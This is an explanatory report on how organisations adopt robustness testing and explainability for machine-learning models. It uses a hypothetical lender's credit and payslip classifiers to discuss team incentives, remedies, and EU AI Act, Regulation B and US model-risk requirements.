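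The costs and benefits of delaying a release often fall on different people. Suppose a payslip classifier would save the lender 40,000 dollars a week in manual checks, but it fails its robustness test and needs two more weeks of work. The product manager loses 80,000 dollars of visible savings. If the lender releases the classifier anyway and forgers exploit it, the loss appears months later in the fraud department's budget. If the lender fixes it first, nobody will know how much fraud the delay prevented. A product manager who wants to override the test is responding sensibly to these incentives.

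Making a test compulsory does not solve the problem. Deng and colleagues found companies in regulated fields such as finance and healthcare that formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the skills to do it.

To win support from managers, practitioners point to legal requirements, long-term profit and reputation, or customer demand, or they try to reduce the effort involved. In two studies, explainability work gained support once teams could show that customers wanted it. Appeals to profit are riskier, because some companies then do only as much as their public image requires.

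### Tools that do not fit the pipeline

More than 100 of the studies found that tools and guidelines were too general for the work people were doing. Deng and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of over 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe. The executives' organisations had trouble applying large technology companies' guidelines, largely because the guidelines did not correspond to particular stages of a pipeline.

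Existing tools concentrate on a finished model's outputs and give little help with labelling data or designing features. They also need adapting to each industry. In finance, for example, the law restricts the collection of demographic data and has its own definition of discrimination, so a general fairness toolkit may require data that a lender does not hold. Attack libraries need similar adaptation, because someone who knows both the code and the loan business has to specify which changes to the input are possible.

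Only 19 of the 161 studies proposed something new for a particular application, industry or pipeline stage. In many of these, the researchers designed their tools with the intended users. One group worked with ten practitioners on Farsight, which helps developers identify possible harms while prototyping software that uses a language model. Another worked with developers and compliance specialists to design a template for assessing a system's impact, and users found the template practical.

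A tool made for one kind of pipeline has fewer users than a general library, and so fewer people to maintain it, a drawback of tailoring that Deng and colleagues do not discuss. The lender would do better to keep the general library and put the rules for loan applications in its own wrapper.

### No agreed standard for a good result

For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed 15 people who use explanation methods on models that process text. Nine or ten worked in industry (the paper gives both figures) and the rest in universities. SHAP and LIME were the most popular methods, but 11 of the 15 said the methods they used did not meet their goals.

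Part of the difficulty was deciding on the goal. Seven participants used "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably, while others drew a distinction. No standard tests existed for comparing two explanations of the same prediction, and reference explanations written by people were expensive or unavailable. Lack of subject knowledge was another obstacle. An engineer who sees which words drove a prediction about a medical text may not know whether those words make medical sense.

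In *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026) asked eight practitioners at Daimler Truck to define what explanations a real driver-assistance feature should provide. ("RE" stands for requirements engineering, which means deciding and recording what a system must do.) The participants thought aloud as they collected, wrote down and checked the requirements.

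At the first step, the participants had no shared idea of what an explanation was, and their brainstorming drifted towards performance and safety, which were easier to measure. At the second, they did not know how to write a testable requirement. By the third, they were often discussing the wording of a requirement instead of whether an explanation would help the user. They also struggled with legal terms, and no lawyer took part. The findings are preliminary and come from one company, but they show how vagueness at the start makes a later release check impossible.

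The lender could avoid some of this by defining a good explanation as one that helps loan officers do a specific task. For example, it could take 40 past applications and insert a false missed payment into each. The requirement might be that officers who see the model's reasons find at least 30 of the errors, and clearly more than officers who see only the score. This test would not cover every purpose of an explanation, but it would give the developers a way to tell whether their tool falls short.

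Robustness testing has the opposite problem. It produces a precise number that may mean little to the people who must act on it. Deng and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then tried to justify the model with the ones they had picked. A team could do the same with attacks and perturbation budgets. The lender can prevent this by dividing responsibility for the decision before the test. The fraud team estimates what a successful attack would cost, the data scientists choose the attacks, and the head of lending decides how much risk to accept.

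### Remedies and the evidence for them

None of these five research teams compared similar groups of developers with and without a remedy. Support for most remedies comes from interviews or experience with ordinary software.

A shared platform team could maintain the attack library, the test environment and the link to the registry for every model in the company. Model teams would then get the test without needing to know about the library. This fits the findings of Mink and colleagues, whose participants said they would look for a defence first in a Python package or in the cloud platform they already used. Deng and colleagues also cite a study in which fairness testing became a habit for some developers, especially where their employer supported them in learning and using the toolkits, but that study did not measure the effect of a platform team. Each model team would still have to write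 its own threat model, because a central team cannot know which fields a loan applicant can falsify.

**Security staff inside model teams.** A team could bring in a security specialist or make one of its data scientists a "champion" who promotes security among colleagues. Mink and colleagues cite research in which champions increased awareness of security and the use of protective measures, but the teams studied built ordinary software. They warn that a champion may not know how to defend a model, and that colleagues may leave all security to the specialist.

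ART's Kubeflow component had three flaws, and ordinary security skills might not have been enough to find them all. Two involved Python's eval function, which a standard code scanner may flag, so a security engineer could have found them without knowing anything about adversarial examples. The third was the unsafe loading of model files, which typical scanner rules can miss. To find it, the engineer might have needed a colleague who understood such files.

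**Default checks with recorded exceptions.** This arrangement requires the test for every model unless someone signs a dated exception and gives a reason. Kumar and colleagues proposed a similar discipline in 2020, adapted from the secure development process that software companies already use. Mink and colleagues add that it would reserve time for security before the deadline becomes the priority. Deng and colleagues conclude from their review, mainly on the basis of interviews, that responsible-AI work lasts longer when it is part of product reviews and launch decisions. They also describe how such procedures can become mere formalities. Research on employment law found that companies set up compliance procedures that courts accepted as evidence of care, even when the companies' behaviour had not changed.

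A record of exceptions at least makes this visible. If 12 of the lender's models fail in a year and managers approve 11 of them anyway, either the threshold is wrong or the test is a formality. Exceptions should expire after a few months. Whoever signs one should be responsible for the losses if an attack succeeds, which would partly correct the product manager's incentives.

**Training.** Kakkad and colleagues used a game to teach students about attacks on machine learning. Fifteen students spent up to 15 minutes on each of two exercises. One asked them to poison the training data of a bakery's chatbot until it misclassified a biscuit. Afterwards, more of them saw a connection between machine learning and security. The researchers measured only the students' opinions, immediately after the exercise, and most of the students already specialised in information security. The study therefore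 cannot show whether such training leads anyone to build a safer model.

A short course may not be enough. Mink and colleagues gave participants a definition and examples of attacks, but several still misunderstood what an attacker needs or which defences work until they had a detailed discussion. The lender could instead have its data scientists attack their own payslip classifier with a specialist's help, which would teach the method and test the model at the same time.

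**A process with named roles.** OpenSSF's *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)*, published in August 2025 by the Open Source Security Foundation, sets out the most detailed process. It starts with a set of minimum controls and a risk assessment, then lists threats, protective measures and tools for each stage of the pipeline. ART appears among the tools for experiments and Foolbox among those for live services. The guide assigns a security practitioner to every stage, alongside these roles:

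| Stage | Other roles |
|---|---|
| Planning and design | Solution architect, machine-learning engineer |
| Data engineering | Data engineer |
| Experimentation | Data scientist |
| Pipeline development and testing | Data scientist, software developer, test engineer |
| Continuous integration | Machine-learning engineer, test engineer, infrastructure engineer |
| Continuous deployment | Machine-learning engineer, infrastructure engineer |
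| Continuous training, serving and monitoring | Machine-learning engineer |

The table helps with the confusion that Mink and colleagues found, but it leaves gaps. The data scientist has no role once the model is live, although monitoring may show that an attack has exploited a choice made during training. For most stages, the table lists several people but not who decides when they disagree. The guide describes a security governance lead who defines what counts as secure enough, but this person does not appear at any stage. The guide comes closer to assigning responsibility when it recommends that whoever is responsible for a pipeline's security testing sign the pipeline before deployment.

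Putting a security practitioner at every stage is also expensive. A company that retrains 200 models every month has 2,400 releases a year. If the practitioner spent one hour on each of the nine stages of each release, the work would take 21,600 hours a year, or nearly 13 full-time staff. The company would have to automate most of the checks and reserve people for the riskiest models. OpenSSF bases its process on how software companies built security into DevOps, and reports no trial of it with machine-learning teams.

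### When limited use is a reasonable choice

Some companies have good reasons not to use these tools. Many of the models that Mink and colleagues' participants built were for forecasting sales or estimating property values, and an outsider may have little to gain from fooling them. Many companies also give outsiders no access to their models, as noted earlier. Several of Dhaini and colleagues' participants thought that giving up accuracy for a more explainable model mattered mainly in high-stakes fields such as medicine and law. Where little was at stake, they prioritised performance.

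A rough calculation supports this view. Suppose robustness testing costs 30,000 dollars a year per model and halves the chance of a successful attack. If p is the yearly chance of an attack without testing and L is the loss it would cause, testing pays for itself only when:

0.5 × p × L > 30,000

The lender might use a model to predict how many staff its call centre needs. If an attack on that model would cost at most 50,000 dollars, testing is not worthwhile even if an attack is certain. For a payslip classifier, where an attack could cost two million dollars, testing pays for itself if the yearly chance of an attack is above 3%.

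However, a company's decision not to test is reasonable only if somebody has considered the risk. The participant who thought that attackers needed access to internal systems had underestimated the danger, so a decision not to test based on that belief would have been a mistake. The company may also overlook losses to other people, such as customers whose data leak or applicants whom the model wrongly declines. In one survey that Deng and colleagues describe, the US public gave more weight to transparency, accountability and privacy than practitioners did. The people a model affects may therefore disagree with developers who consider it low-risk.

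The lender could therefore ask each model's owner to answer three questions in writing: who can influence the model's inputs or training data, what they could gain, and who would bear the loss. For the call-centre model, this would take a few minutes and lead to a decision not to test. The owner would reconsider if the model's use changed, for instance if the lender began using its forecasts to set staff pay. Whether to use explanations is a separate decision, because TreeSHAP takes so little compute during development that it can be worth using to find errors even in a model that nobody would attack.

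## What do laws and standards require?

Neither EU nor US law sets a minimum robust accuracy or prescribes a method of explanation. The EU's AI Act requires certain systems to withstand attacks, including adversarial examples, but this requirement does not apply until December 2027. US lenders must already give declined applicants specific reasons, whatever kind of model they use.

### Which of the lender's systems the AI Act covers

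The AI Act's strictest technical duties apply to high-risk systems. These include safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems with a use listed in Annex III. Point 5(b) of that annex, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect financial fraud.

Suppose the lender also offers loans in the EU. Its loan model is clearly high-risk, because the European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives a nearly identical example, a score based on payment behaviour and income that supports consumer credit decisions. The payslip classifier probably falls under the fraud exception, but forgers have an obvious motive to attack it, so the lender would have to test it for its own protection.

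The language-model assistant is harder to classify. The Commission treats customer support as outside point 5(b) if it plays no part in assessing credit. The closest example to the assistant's summaries is a tool that summarises medical reports for decisions on healthcare benefits, which is exempt if the case handler must review the relevant information before deciding. By analogy, the lender's summaries would be exempt only if loan officers also checked the documents, which would use up some of the time the summaries save.

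The Act divides duties between providers, which develop systems, and deployers, which use them. The lender built the loan model for its own use, so it has both sets of duties.

### When the duties apply

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but six days earlier the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The regulation cites delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities as the reason.

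A credit model already in service on 2 December 2027 is exempt until its design changes significantly. The regulation does not specify whether routine retraining counts as a significant change. The lender could argue that retraining the same kind of tree model on newer loans leaves the design unchanged, whereas switching to a neural network would clearly change it. The exemption could also discourage improvements, because adding a new defence might count as a significant change and bring the model under the full rules.

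### Article 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. The full text, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, sets no numerical threshold, but it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

Researchers use "robustness" more broadly than the Act does. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that in machine learning, robustness concerns unintended changes in a model's output, whether their cause is adversarial or accidental. Article 15 covers errors and faults in its paragraph on robustness, and attacks in its paragraph on cybersecurity. The lender's drift test therefore belongs under robustness, while its robust accuracy, despite the name, is evidence of cybersecurity.

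The cybersecurity paragraph requires the provider, where appropriate, to take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. A release check that runs only evasion attacks would leave most of this list untested and would not detect an attack on the live service.

The same paragraph concerns "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. An outsider who poisons the training data fits that description. It is less clear whether an applicant who overstates their income does, because the lender invited them to fill in the form. The lender should include such applicants in its threat model anyway, since the loss is the same either way.

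Systems that continue to learn after release must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The lender has such a loop because it retrains on loans that its previous model approved. Lawyers could dispute, however, whether periodic retraining counts as continuing to learn. The lender could approve a small random sample of borderline applicants whom its model would decline, to see how well they repay.

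Under the Omnibus, a high-risk system that meets the conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on products with digital elements, counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. This rule is unlikely to help a lender that runs its model only as an internal service.

### Articles 13 and 12: instructions and logs

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to come with instructions for its users. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, these must state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider tested the system, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect them. An accurate entry for the loan model would give its robust accuracy with the threat model and test date.

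Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output, and the instructions to describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to explain that output. The AAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, matches explainability techniques to these requirements and to the duty to describe human oversight. Article 13 does not require SHAP or an explain endpoint, and a model simple enough to read could serve the same purpose.

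Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Article 12 fixes the contents of the logs only for certain biometric systems, so the lender must choose what to log. The AAI Institute's *Record keeping* guide recommends logging inputs, outputs, times, changes made by users and any failure to meet performance targets.

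*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary system logs are insufficient where people and AI make decisions together, because many failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. The lender's log might show that the model scored an applicant at 24% and a loan officer approved the loan, but not whether the officer saw the model's explanation or why they disagreed with the score. A field for the officer's reason would supply part of the missing information.

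### Article 86: explaining a decision to the person affected

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers most Annex III systems, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. It applies only when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

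The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, which applies from 2 August 2026 according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* page. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, and the exemption for existing systems covers almost the whole Act. On a literal reading, declined applicants therefore can't yet use Article 86 against a credit model now in service, though a court could decide otherwise.

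Applicants also have rights under the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR. According to an opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms in society, Article 86 matters only where the GDPR gives no right to an explanation. The GDPR right covers decisions made solely by automated means, such as the lender's automatic declines. Article 86 would therefore add most when a loan officer makes the final decision.

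In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about an automated credit check, that handing over a complex formula does not satisfy the GDPR. The court suggested that a company could show how different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, asks for more in its position paper *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). It wants explanations under Article 86 of the AI Act to tell people which of their data the system used and how it reached the outcome, so that they can recognise a violation of their rights.

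### What the standards offer

A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements once the EU has cited the standard in its Official Journal. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The first harmonised standard, EN 18286, covers quality management. The Commission announced its citation on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

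The standards most relevant to a release check are still drafts:

| Subject | Position |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | Submitted for formal comment in May 2026, with publication planned for January 2027 |
| Accuracy and robustness | Comments on an earlier draft closed in January 2026 |
| Logging and transparency (prEN 18229) | In development |

The first row comes from iTeh's *prEN 18282* page and the second from ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* (2025). Teams should track these drafts by title, because 18229-2 was once the number for accuracy and robustness, but Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, now lists it as the number for transparency.

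The cybersecurity draft may come closest to defining what counts as a pass. According to its scope, given in DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), it will provide objective criteria for deciding whether a technical or organisational solution adequately addresses a vulnerability, including adversarial examples. These criteria need not be numerical, so the lender may still have to choose its own threshold. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported a request for more openness in this work.

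NIST's 2025 taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, helps with an earlier step, defining the threat model. It classifies attacks by the stage of learning they target and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The lender can go through it and record why it included or excluded each attack. The taxonomy is voluntary and sets no pass mark.

Two international documents on the robustness of neural networks appear in Portail Qualité's *Trustworthy AI* (2024). ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 surveys ways to assess robustness, and ISO/IEC 24029-2 explains how to use formal methods to verify a network over a chosen range of inputs. Both leave the user to choose the input range and decide what result is acceptable. They would help with the payslip network but were not written for the lender's decision trees.

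### Why a list of SHAP values is not a statement of reasons

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, generally require a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If the lender declines, it must give its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can request them. It can't simply state that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary on Regulation B advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to be helpful, and requires the reasons to reflect factors the lender actually considered.

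The earlier applicant scored 24% against an average of 12%, with 9 points from missed payments, 6 from existing debt and −3 from a long time in the same job. The lender can't send the applicant this list as it stands. Time in the job counted in the applicant's favour, so it isn't a reason for declining them. The lender must also describe the other features in words that identify the actual problem. An applicant can't interpret a column name such as "bureau_var_17", and might not learn from a vague label such as "credit history" that the problem was missed payments.

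The baseline raises a further difficulty. For scoring systems, the commentary accepts a comparison with the average of all applicants or with applicants who only just passed. Suppose the second group scores 19% on average, with missed payments adding 5 points to the overall average, debt adding 1 and time in the job adding 1. Subtracting these from the declined applicant's contributions gives a different order:

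| Feature | Compared with all applicants | Compared with applicants who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | +9 | +4 |
| Existing debt | +6 | +5 |
| Time in current job | −3 | −4 |
| Total difference | +12 | +5 |

Here the lender can name both missed payments and debt, so the order hardly matters. With 20 features, the choice of baseline could determine which four reasons the applicant sees. Under the commentary, lenders may also use other methods that give substantially similar results, but its examples involve scorecards that award points for each factor. A lender that uses SHAP on a tree model with interacting features should test how often its reasons match those from an accepted comparison.

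The reasons must also come from the model or person that made the decision. If a fallback model or a loan officer declined the application, the main model's SHAP values may not reflect the actual reasons. Before generating the letter, the lender therefore has to record which model or person made the decision.

In some ways the law requires less than SHAP provides. The notice can name "missed payments" without giving the 9 points or explaining how the factor counted against the applicant. An overnight job is also fast enough to meet the 30-day limit.

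### US guidance on model risk

US bank supervisors revised their guidance on model risk on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7, issued in 2011. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced the same guidance to national banks. The change also rescinded 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

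The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than 30 billion dollars in assets, and it is not enforceable. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act if poor control of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance covers conventional machine learning but excludes generative AI and AI agents, so it would apply to the loan model and not to the assistant. Banks must still choose suitable controls for the excluded systems.

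The Federal Reserve's guidance describes validation as a check on a model's design, a comparison of its outputs with real outcomes, and continued monitoring. Validation generally comes before first use, but an urgent business need can justify using a model earlier with extra limits. For models whose theory is hard to assess, the guidance suggests interpretability measures or comparisons with other models. It doesn't mention adversarial attacks, so a bank could follow all of it without running ART, although a validator could cite "effective challenge" by independent experts as grounds to ask for an attack test.

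### Turning duties into records

A pipeline can produce much of the evidence for these duties, but each one also requires a judgement:

| Duty | What the pipeline can record | What a person must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Withstand attacks (Article 15) | Model hash, attack, budget, sample, library version and result | Whether the threat model is realistic and the result is appropriate |
| Inform users (Article 13) | Instructions filled in from the latest test results | Whether loan officers can understand and use them |
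| Keep logs (Article 12) | Inputs, scores, model versions, alerts and overrides | Which events could reveal a risk |
| Explain decisions (Article 86, Regulation B) | The deciding component, contributions, baseline and letter sent | Whether the reasons are accurate, specific and clear |
| Manage model risk (US guidance) | Inventory entry, validation results and exceptions | Whether the model suits its purpose |

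"Appropriate" is the hardest legal term to turn into code. *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes conceptual tests for deciding which protective measures are appropriate, but someone has to apply them to each model. The lender could have its head of lending sign a document that sets the threshold, explains the choice and expires after a year. The pipeline would then enforce the threshold and block any release without a valid signature.

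The pipeline can also flag any release that adds a feature, changes the type of model or extends the model's use to a new product, and hold that release until a lawyer has recorded a decision on whether the change is significant.

### Real testing or paperwork

Banking offers some evidence that regulation leads to real work. The validation staff Arya and colleagues consulted had specific questions about their models, and the finance teams Bhatt and colleagues interviewed needed material for mandatory internal audits. By then, US supervisors had expected banks to validate models for years, which probably contributed to this demand. Neither study measured whether the models improved.

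The AI Act could create a similar demand for attack tests. A provider can't honestly state the level of cybersecurity it tested a system against without running a test. Companies that breach the duties for high-risk systems can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, with lower limits for smaller companies.

Sceptics can point out that a company could easily satisfy the wording. Credit-scoring models don't need approval from an outside assessor, so the lender would judge its own compliance. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* checklist includes a yes-or-no item on whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness test reports, and the answer would be yes even if the report showed that the model had failed. There is a precedent in the fairness tests that Deng and colleagues describe, which were officially required but rarely staffed.

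In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues instead that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus delayed the requirements without fixing this. If that is right, companies may spend money on documentation that they could have spent on testing. Because the high-risk duties have been postponed, nobody can yet measure their effect on documentation or testing.

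Compliance seems most likely to become mere paperwork where a company can choose its own test and publish only the score. The lender could run FGSM with a tiny perturbation budget and truthfully report a robust accuracy of 85%. A supervisor who also had the attack settings, the sample and the model file could rerun the test with a stronger attack and measure how much of that accuracy remained.
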